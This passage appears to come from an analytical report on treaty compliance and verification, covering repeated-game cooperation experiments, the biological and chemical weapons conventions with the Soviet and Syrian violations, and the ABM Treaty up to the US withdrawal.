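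Experimenters make the length of a game uncertain by letting a computer decide after each round whether it continues. If the chance of another round is 90 per cent, a player who cares about total earnings should behave as if δ were 0.9. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played such games under 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were in studies co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results hold without those studies.

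With perfect checking, complying can be worthwhile only if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). In their first game, 34 per cent of people complied in the opening round when this condition failed and 51 per cent when it held. By their seventh game, after changing partners each time, 14 and 49 per cent did. People learned to cheat when complying could not be worthwhile, but about half still cheated in the opening round when it could be.

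Exposure accounts for much of this, because it makes complying depend on trust in the partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high cooperation only in games where complying pays even for someone with little confidence in the partner. When a player needed to be more than 50 per cent sure that the partner would comply, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. By the fifteenth game, 63 per cent complied in the opening round when 50 per cent confidence or less was enough, compared with 20 per cent in all other games. The 50 per cent condition is equivalent to (R − P)/(T − S) ≥ 1 − δ, so in the modern theory the 1965 index determines how large δ, the chance of another round, must be.

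Three of the pooled games had a δ of 0.875. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 3 and P = 1, the first had T = 3.7 and S = 0.3, and 86 per cent of players complied in the opening round of their seventh game. The second had T = 4 and S = −6, the third had T = 7 and S = −3, and about a third of players complied in each. In the second game, cheating on a player who complied gained 1 point, but complying while the other player cheated earned 7 points less than cheating too. Only 20 people played each of the second and third games, so the exact rates are uncertain.

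An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette with 266 people varied both the payoffs and the chance of another round. The table shows the estimated share of players who always cheated, with payoffs on the same scale of R = 3 and P = 1.

| Gain from cheating (T − R) | Exposure (P − S) | Always cheated, δ = 0.5 | Always cheated, δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 3.7 | 91% | 66% |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 76% | 11% |
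| 0.2 | 1.1 | 49% | 0% |

Players cooperated more when the payoff from cheating was lower and when the game was likely to last longer, as the formulas predict. But the gain and the exposure fell together, so we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more. Even with a gain of 0.2, about half the players always cheated when the game was as likely to end as to continue.

Practice also made players respond much more to the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated this effect for a game where the gain and the exposure are each half of R − P. Raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent would lift opening cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in a player's first game, but from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. Players were also 12 percentage points more likely to start by complying if their previous partner had done so. Governments rarely practise an agreement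 fifteen times with different partners, so the weaker effect in the first game may be the better guide to how they behave.

### When the evidence may be wrong

In all of those games, each player saw exactly what the other had done. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, kept the average payoffs the same and varied only what players saw. The payoffs were T = 50.2, R = 42.2, P = 19.8 and S = 11.8, with a 90 per cent chance of another round. Some players saw their partner's choices exactly. Others saw signals that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. In one version both players saw both signals, and in another each saw only the signal about their partner. The rates below come from the last four games of each session.

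| What players saw | People | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact choices | 66 | 65% | 46% |
| Noisy signals, visible to both | 68 | 73% | 58% |
| Noisy signals, each visible to one player | 72 | 61% | 46% |

Noisy monitoring did not reduce cooperation, and over all rounds people cooperated significantly more when both could see the noisy signals than when monitoring was exact. But noise made players slower to punish apparent cheating. The most popular cooperative strategies under exact monitoring punished a single breach, whereas players with noisy signals tended to let one bad signal pass, and some waited for two or three in a row. Players who were the only ones to see the signal about their partner were just as slow to start punishing, but less willing to return to cooperation afterwards.

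Players had good reason to be patient with bad signals. Even when both complied, each round had a 19 per cent chance of at least one false signal of cheating. A pair that stopped cooperating for good at the first bad signal would on average have kept only 37 per cent of the benefit of complying together. Players could also risk being patient, because the gain from cheating was small compared with what they stood to lose. Leaving false alarms aside, a 4 per cent chance of detection per round would have been enough to deter cheating with these payoffs, and the signals detected 90 per cent of cheating.

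Cooperation did fall in experiments with much poorer information. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe one by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama in which each player privately received a signal of the other's choice that was right either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. In the opening round, 78 per cent cooperated with the better signal and 44 per cent with the worse one, which is about what one would expect if the game were played only once. A weaker signal requires a stronger reaction to deter cheating, because a cheat is only slightly more likely than an honest player to trigger it. But players reacted less strongly to the weaker signal. They were 17 percentage points less likely to cooperate after a bad signal than after a good one, compared with 51 points when the signal was more accurate.

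In a smaller experiment with 16 people, Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder occasionally altered the payoffs so that a player seemed to have been betrayed. Players who learned afterwards which payoffs were false cooperated 68 per cent of the time, while those who never found out cooperated 21 per cent of the time. Sixteen people are too few to settle much, but the difference is large.

Players must also be able to respond to the particular person who cheated. John Duffy and Jack Ochs had people play in groups of six or fourteen, with a new partner every round whose actions they could see but whose identity they didn't know. In theory, such a group can sustain cooperation if everyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too, so that the cheating eventually spreads back to whoever began it. But cooperation fell to the level of one-shot games, while people who kept the same partner cooperated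 slightly more as they gained experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that anonymous groups are unlikely to cooperate unless they are small and the payoffs favour it. This is a more severe form of the problem that Oye saw in agreements with many parties.

### A race with everything in view

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a competition modelled on AI development. The 340 people who completed it played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They saw each other's choices after each round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 units, and if they tied, each player got 50.

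The payments in each round were much smaller. In the usual notation, they were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Since P is higher than R, both players earned more in a round if both were unsafe than if both were safe, so a single round was not a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty came at the end, when a winner could lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

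From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the data did not support this. They added the 10 per cent group later.

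The payoffs suggest one reason the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, the average length by design, two players who always chose safe development would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that player would win and earn an average of 109 units at the lowest risk level and 99 at the highest. The gain from cheating once was therefore large in every group. Perfect monitoring did little to offset it, because a player who copied a rival's unsafe choices could keep pace but could not catch up unless the rival slowed down.

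The rival's previous choice was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. In one statistical model, the odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high after the rival had chosen it. The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead clearly reduced unsafe choices in only one version of the analysis, and only when both players had been safe in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that the patterns do not prove that one choice caused the next. In their experiment, unsafe development endangered only the company that chose it, whereas a real accident could harm rivals and the public.

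### From volunteers to governments

Participants in all of these studies had little to lose. Those in the monitoring experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues earned about $33 on average, and the Nottingham students earned less than £5. Gächter and colleagues cite studies of related games in which higher stakes made little difference, but no laboratory can reproduce a loss like defeat in war.

The experimenters also told volunteers the payoffs. A government has to estimate what a weapon would be worth to itself and to its rival, and the two governments may disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

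The monitoring was artificial too. A computer added the errors at random, so a cheater could not make detection less likely by hiding a factory or turning away inspectors. Signals arrived after every round, so nobody had to wait years to learn of a breach. Players who revealed a choice gave away nothing else, so these experiments cannot test the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

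Finally, each player was one person who could respond to a breach in the next round. A government may first have to persuade its legislature, armed forces and allies, and a company has to consider its board and investors. Such groups might calculate more carefully than a student in a laboratory, but they may also take much longer to respond to a breach they detect.

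## Biological and chemical weapons

Governments have differed widely over the value of biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban weapons that the strongest armies had come to think of little use, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union broke the biological treaty on an enormous scale, and Syria used poison gas for years after joining the chemical one. A ban can therefore fail even when the strongest parties have little to gain from cheating.

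### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which spread disease through bacteria, viruses or other organisms. He asked for nothing in return. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) presents the declassified papers behind the decision. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme, which the Vietnam War had already made unpopular. The president's science advisers recommended that the United States stop all offensive work and destroy its stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, sent studies to Henry Kissinger, his former colleague and Nixon's national security adviser,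 to argue that the weapons were very risky and had limited military use.

Germs make poor battlefield weapons. Infected soldiers take days to fall ill, so germs cannot stop an attack already under way. Wind and sunlight make the dose hard to predict, and a contagious disease can spread to the attacker's own troops. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter others from using germs. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, later recalled Nixon saying that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

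The Americans also had an interest in what other countries believed. Meselson argued in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, his April 1969 briefing to senators, that the United States could strongly, and perhaps decisively, influence whether others sought these weapons. Germ weapons are cheap, so a poor country might use them to threaten a nuclear power. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of Ed Regis's history of the American programme, notes that secret field trials had shown that germ weapons could kill on a huge scale. It calls it plausible that Nixon was trying to persuade other countries, misleadingly, that the weapons were not worth the effort. The claim that germ weapons were useless was therefore truest for a country that already had a large nuclear arsenal.

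Nixon cared little about the treaty that followed. In private, he called it "the silly biological warfare thing, which doesn't mean anything". Wellerstein (2013) quotes the remark in *Nixon and the bomb*, taking it from the historian Francis Gavin, and suggests that Nixon signed so many arms-control agreements partly because he didn't take them seriously.

### A treaty without inspectors

Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether an activity is legal therefore depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but it could use the same equipment to grow anthrax for a weapon.

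The Convention set up no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as did the United States, Britain, France and China.

The United States could accept this because it had already decided to give up germ weapons whatever the Soviets did. It saw no gain from cheating, and it risked little if the Soviets cheated, because its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. For the Americans, at least, the ban was a case of what Oye calls Harmony.

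However, a country that thinks a weapon is useless cannot easily punish a cheat by building that weapon again. In the earlier example with a gain of 0.2, very little checking was enough because the cheat lost 2 points a year once the agreement ended. If the cheat loses only 0.02 points a year, because its rival will not rearm, even certain detection would not deter it. The other parties would need a different penalty, such as sanctions.

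### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and membership records. But *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman 2009) describes how Soviet leaders secretly broke the treaty and expanded their research. Soon after signing it, they created Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height in the 1980s, the whole programme employed roughly 60,000 people by the usual estimates. They prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons and bred bacteria that could resist antibiotics. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year of wartime production. The US stocks that Nixon ordered destroyed had included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to Wampler.

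In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant and said so the following year, but it had no right to inspect the site. Outside experts disagreed, and in the 1980s the biologist Matthew Meselson found the Soviet account plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992. In 1994 the team reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and that animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

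Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. They privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely because Russia would not open its military laboratories.

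For most of the programme's life, other countries had seen little that proved a breach. This should not have reassured them much, because when checking is very poor, a rival that cheats looks almost the same as one that complies. Suppose an observer is 80 per cent sure that a rival is complying, and would have a 5 per cent chance each year of discovering any cheating. After ten years without a discovery, the observer should be only 87 per cent sure. If the yearly chance of discovery were 30 per cent, the observer should be more than 99 per cent sure after the same ten years.

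### Why the Soviet leaders did it

Historians cannot be certain why the Soviet leaders cheated, because most of the military records remain closed. The leaders may have seen a use for germs that the Americans had dismissed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, wrote that planners meant to fire smallpox and plague at enemy cities in an all-out war. Slow and unpredictable effects matter less in attacks on cities than on a battlefield. New science may also have raised the expected gain. In the early 1970s, at about the time the leadership was agreeing to ban biological weapons, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded it that genetic engineering could produce much better ones.

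The Soviet leaders may have been wrong about the gain. They had thousands of nuclear warheads to destroy those cities, so it is hard to see what plague would have added. But an institute or a ministry can gain from cheating even if its country does not, and some of the people advising the leaders stood to benefit from the work. Soviet biology had suffered for decades from official hostility to genetics, and military money could help rebuild it. *Trump-Xi Summit*, a 2026 article by Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, lists prestige and bureaucratic autonomy among the goals that can lead a state to pursue germ weapons.

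Distrust may also explain the Soviet programme, since the Soviets had some reason to doubt that the Americans had ended theirs. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had said that spraying bacteria over the Soviet Union could halt an invasion of Western Europe. Nixon's order still allowed research on defence, including any offensive work this required. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small, forbidden stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet programme.

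The Senate's findings cannot have started the expansion of the Soviet programme, because the Soviet Union had founded Biopreparat before the Senate published them. Earlier suspicion may have played a part. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American double agents made matters worse by feeding the Soviets false reports that the United States was continuing a secret programme.

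Alibek's account suggests that the suspicion was sincere, at least among the scientists. He wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating until he joined a Soviet delegation to American sites in December 1991. He found no weapons programme there, but his superiors still wanted a report that one existed.

The Soviet leaders seem to have expanded the programme because they hoped for a better weapon, and distrust then helped to keep it going. Visits to American sites might have eased the distrust, as they did for Alibek. But a government that wanted the weapon would have given it up only if it feared being caught and facing a penalty it cared about. The Americans' belief that germ weapons were useless removed their own temptation to cheat but not the Soviet one.

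### Why armies gave up gas

Chemical weapons poison people directly, with agents such as chlorine, mustard gas and the nerve agent sarin. In the First World War, gas injured around a million soldiers, but it caused only about one in a hundred military deaths and did not break the deadlock in the trenches. Armies have since equipped their troops with masks and suits, so gas now mainly slows a prepared enemy. An advancing attacker must also wear these hot, clumsy suits to cross the poisoned ground. A mobile army with accurate explosives therefore gains little from gas.

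The political scientist Richard Price doubts that this explains the ban. In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), he notes that people have condemned many new weapons as cruel and then accepted them. He argues that gas was different partly because governments agreed in 1899 not to use shells designed to spread it, before anyone had a working version to give up. Governments that later used gas therefore had to deny it or make excuses. Over time, people came to see restraint as a mark of civilised conduct.

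The Pacific war supports Price's argument. American troops were fighting Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where gas would have worked well, and by 1945 Japan had little ability to retaliate with gas. Some Americans called for using it, but the United States kept to its policy of not using gas first. The taboo can be weak, however. In the 1980s Iraq gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens, and other governments did little about it.

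Both explanations can be true, since the shame and political damage from breaking a taboo reduce what a party gains by cheating. But neither consideration may do much to restrain a party that cares little about its reputation and is fighting people without masks.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members must declare their chemical weapons, the plants that made them and many civilian plants that handle dangerous ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations through routine inspections, in which its staff count the weapons, watch their destruction and visit civilian factories.

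Routine inspections cover only what a country has declared. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The accused country cannot refuse, but it may cover equipment and papers unrelated to the complaint, which makes inspectors less likely to learn other secrets. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours.

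No member demanded a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first quarter-century. An accuser would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and a cheat that had moved its weapons in time would appear innocent. The accused might also demand an inspection in return.

The routine system has achieved much more. By July 2023 countries had destroyed, under OPCW supervision, all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents they had declared. Russia and the United States had owned more than nine-tenths of this. The treaty was not the only cause, because Congress had already ordered in 1985 that most of the American stock be destroyed. But inspectors let each country confirm that the other was destroying its weapons too, which nobody could do under the biological treaty.

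### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. They killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia helped arrange an alternative, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country by the following summer.

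By then, government helicopters were already dropping chlorine on rebel towns. Sarin killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had also dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people at Douma in 2018. In a 2019 study, Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks during the war. They attributed about 98 per cent to the government, and most came after Ghouta.

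The reasons gas is of little use to a modern army hardly applied in this war. The government was short of reliable infantry and wanted to avoid street fighting. Families sheltered from shells in cellars, where chlorine and sarin sink because they are heavier than air. The victims had no protective suits, and the rebels had no comparable weapon to retaliate with. Within about a day of the gas attack on Douma, the last rebel group there agreed to leave, although weeks of bombardment had already weakened it.

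A government that fears being overthrown also has less reason to care about later punishment, such as a decade of sanctions, because its rulers may not survive the year. A weapon's value to Washington or Moscow is therefore a poor guide to how tempting it will be in Damascus.

Other countries discovered Syria's attacks but had more trouble agreeing on a response. Investigators from a joint United Nations and OPCW mission blamed the government for several attacks, but Russia vetoed the mission's renewal in 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and struck again with Britain and France after the Douma attack. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. None of this harmed Assad as much as losing the war would have.

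The inspectors could also tell that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They raised 26 problems with it and had settled only seven by the time rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new authorities gave them much better access. In May 2026 an OPCW team found extensive documents and undeclared chemical munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) discusses the danger that any remaining stocks could fall into the wrong hands.

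The inspectors had failed to find weapons for more than ten years, but they had given other governments good reason to believe that the country's account was incomplete. The biological treaty had no comparable process for revealing gaps in a country's account.

Syria's position has since improved. The OPCW restored its voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, Al-Monitor reported in *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Syria may also put suspects on trial. In *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, Abdulghany (2026) urges prosecutors to bring chemical weapons charges only where they can identify a specific incident and evidence. This kind of work may be short of money, as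 Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### Gas in current wars

Sudan's civil war may be another case like Syria's. In 2025 the American government concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, but Sudan denied it. Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reported further evidence of possible use.

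The alleged use of chemical weapons in Ukraine is harder to explain by weakness, because Russia has one of the world's largest armies. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and of using tear gas as a weapon, which the Convention also forbids. The OPCW later found tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench but did not say who had used it. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 that Russian use had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations.

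If they are true, the gas is probably meant to drive soldiers out of dugouts into the open, where guns and drones can kill them. Gas is more useful when the front barely moves, so whether it has little value to a modern army depends on the kind of war that army fights. A government can be wrong about what kind of war to expect when it signs a treaty.

### Attempts to add checks to the biological ban

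After the Soviet revelations, members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would add declarations, visits and investigations to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Wampler reports that President George W. Bush's administration doubted that anyone could verify compliance and feared the protocol would put American defence research and companies' secrets at risk.

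Technical doubts about checking a ban on biological weapons are partly justified, because a small team can grow germs with ordinary equipment. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that even restrictions on breweries were once considered, because their equipment can also produce biological weapons. He argues that checking from a distance is difficult without the other country's consent. As an extreme example of the danger of doing so, he cites the 1998 US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link the plant to banned weapons.

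An inspection system can be useful even if it misses some small laboratories. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and had factories that could make germs by the tonne. Regular visits would have made a programme of that size much harder to hide. Russia's refusal to open its military laboratories in the 1990s suggests that getting inspectors in would have been harder than detecting the programme.

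The American position seemed to change on 23 September 2025, when President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged members to spend less time analysing the details and to use the political opening.

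The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, reports that the White House published no plan and that American diplomats submitted no working paper to the members' talks in Geneva that December. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno spoke at a lunchtime side event, where he suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification again at the end, but did not connect it to AI. According to Zanders, DiNanno's colleagues avoided questions about how AI-assisted verification would work and why anyone should trust it.

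Those uses might help find a careless laboratory or a criminal, but a government that hides its work can leave it out of the reports and databases that the software would read. AI could help analysts notice inconsistencies, but inspectors would still need permission to visit a suspicious building.

The wider talks have moved slowly. In December 2025 a working group on strengthening the Convention failed to finish its report, and Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that should have considered it. On verification, the 2025 draft proposed only another working group to develop possible measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group made progress in August 2026 on a body to review new science, but members remained divided over controls on the transfer of materials and technology. They had five negotiating days left to complete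 recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

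## The treaty limiting missile defences, 1972 to 2002

In May 1972, six weeks after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited their defences against long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union broke both treaties. It hid its germ weapons for two decades, but its best-known breach of the ABM Treaty was a single radar that the Americans found before it was working and the Soviets eventually tore down.

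Two enemies could agree to stay undefended because each relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a good defence could take that ability away. A country that struck first might destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, then shoot down the few that the rival launched in reply. Many strategists therefore counted missile defences among the weapons that help an attacker.

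### The cost of stopping one more warhead

In 1966 the American military chiefs wanted to build a missile defence called Nike-X around 25 cities. The estimated cost was $10 billion, or $20 billion to cover 50 cities. Cyrus Vance, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in his *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Vance) to President Johnson* that he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought these figures too low.

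A larger problem was that the Soviet Union could cancel out the defence by adding warheads. In his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, the Air Force general Glenn Kent describes spending most of a year studying every available way to limit the damage from a nuclear attack. He concluded that offensive weapons dominated the balance between the two countries.

Suppose an interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, so that firing two at each warhead stops 91 per cent of them. A defender with 100 interceptors can fire two at each of 50 warheads, and four or five will get through. If the attacker buys 50 more warheads, the defender has nothing left to fire at them, and about 55 get through. The defender needs another 100 interceptors to stop 91 per cent again. If an interceptor and its share of the radars cost twice as much as a warhead, the defender must spend four dollars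 for every dollar the attacker spends.

The defender needs even more interceptors if each one can protect only the city beside it. The attacker can aim its 50 extra warheads at any of 25 cities, so the defender needs 100 more interceptors at every city. Attackers can also use cheap decoys. From 1970 the United States was fitting several separately aimed warheads on a single missile, which made each extra warhead even cheaper.

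A party that secretly broke the treaty would therefore have gained little. A hundred hidden interceptors, each fired at a different warhead, would have stopped about 70 warheads out of a retaliatory strike of 2,000. The other side could have made up the loss by adding 70 warheads, probably for less than the cheat had spent. This would have been legal, because a companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had no comparable way to offset Soviet cheating on germ weapons.

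Both countries' later behaviour fits this reasoning. The United States built one site, Safeguard, and shut it down almost as soon as it was ready in 1975 because it was expensive and ineffective, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, but an American assessment in 1989 found that an attacker could overwhelm their 100 interceptors.

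### Limits that satellites could check

The treaty let each country defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one area each. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land, many of which would have been hard to find and count.

Each country checked the other's compliance using its own national technical means, chiefly satellites, and no inspectors visited the sites. Both promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide anything from them.

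The rules on radars did much to give each side time to respond. A nationwide defence needs large radars that can track many warheads at once. These take years to build, so a country planning such a defence would have to start with them, and its rival would see the construction. But both countries also wanted large radars to warn them of an attack, so they agreed to put any new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outwards. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to guide interceptors that protect the interior.

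The treaty also set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each side could raise suspicions and ask for explanations. The commission had no power to impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017), but it could stop misunderstandings from turning into accusations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, every Soviet activity that the Americans questioned in the early years either stopped or turned out to have an explanation that eased their concern.

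### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a huge radar under construction in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that workers had been building it for several years. The radar faced north-east across almost 3,000 miles of Soviet territory, so it was neither on the edge of the country nor facing outwards.

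Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. In private, some admitted the breach. An arms expert on the Communist Party's staff wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty's rule on early-warning radars (Katayev 1986).

The Soviet Union seems to have broken the rule mainly to save money. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the analyst Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet officials, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had terrible weather and lacked the infrastructure for the project. After much debate, the defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site.

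The radar would have given the Soviet Union little military advantage. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that it would have closed a gap in Soviet warning to the north-east. The only American missiles that could have used the gap were on submarines in the Pacific, and they were an unlikely choice for a surprise attack because they could not destroy Soviet missiles in their silos.

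American officials could not be sure of this at the time. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called such radars the foundation of any nationwide defence. But Robert Gates of the CIA told Congress that they were "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack, and that analysts disagreed about how useful this one would be for missile defence, as Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*. Reagan (1987), in *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives and the President*, listed the radar with other suspicious activities and warned Congress that the Soviet Union might be preparing to defend its whole territory. A nationwide defence would have been a militarily significant violation, even though the radar alone hardly was.

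The United States stayed in the treaty and demanded that the Soviets take the radar down. In 1987 the House of Representatives voted 416–0 that the radar violated the treaty, and the Senate voted 93–2 to call for its removal. The Soviets complained in return about American radars in Greenland and England. They let members of Congress tour the site and then announced a one-year pause in construction. Later they offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would keep to the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. They wanted the treaty to survive because it restricted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's plan for defences in space.

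The Americans could put more effective pressure on the Soviets by withholding a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which Mikhail Gorbachev wanted, than by building more weapons. They refused to conclude it until the radar was gone. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to remove the radar without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that a station "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids" had openly violated the 1972 treaty, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began in 1990, and the two countries signed the new treaty in 1991.

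The Americans took several years to find the radar and another six to get a promise to remove it. They could wait because the radar never worked and because the Soviets would have needed far more than one radar to defend the country. Four years of complaints had not stopped construction. Refusing to sign a new treaty worked, but only because Gorbachev wanted one, and it also spared the United States the costly arms race that Iklé feared.

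### Why the United States left

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice the treaty required, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. No new Russian breach had prompted the withdrawal, and both countries could still see large radars and launch sites by satellite. The main change was in what the Americans thought they could gain from missile defences.

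The cost argument of the 1960s assumed an attacker that could afford to add many warheads. By the late 1990s American officials also worried about countries such as North Korea, which might have only a few. In the earlier example, a defender with 40 interceptors could fire four at each of ten incoming warheads and have a 92 per cent chance of stopping them all, if each interceptor succeeded or failed independently. The same 40 interceptors would stop only about 28 of 2,000 warheads.

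Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, so the Americans had less reason to fear its response. President Bill Clinton had tried to amend the treaty to allow a limited defence, but Russia refused. Better checking could not have saved the treaty, because the United States withdrew openly and legally.

The new defences have not performed as well as the example assumes. The United States eventually had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, but the interceptors had development problems and failed tests. The newest cost $90–100 million each, according to the Arms Control Association's *New ICBM Interceptor to Cost $18 Billion*.

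President Vladimir Putin at first responded mildly, calling the withdrawal a mistake but saying that it did not threaten Russian security. Russia then abandoned START II, an agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past missile defences, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. China has greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal, and American missile defences are probably one of several reasons. This is roughly the response one would expect from the cost argument, although both governments might have bought some of these weapons anyway.

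### Golden Dome

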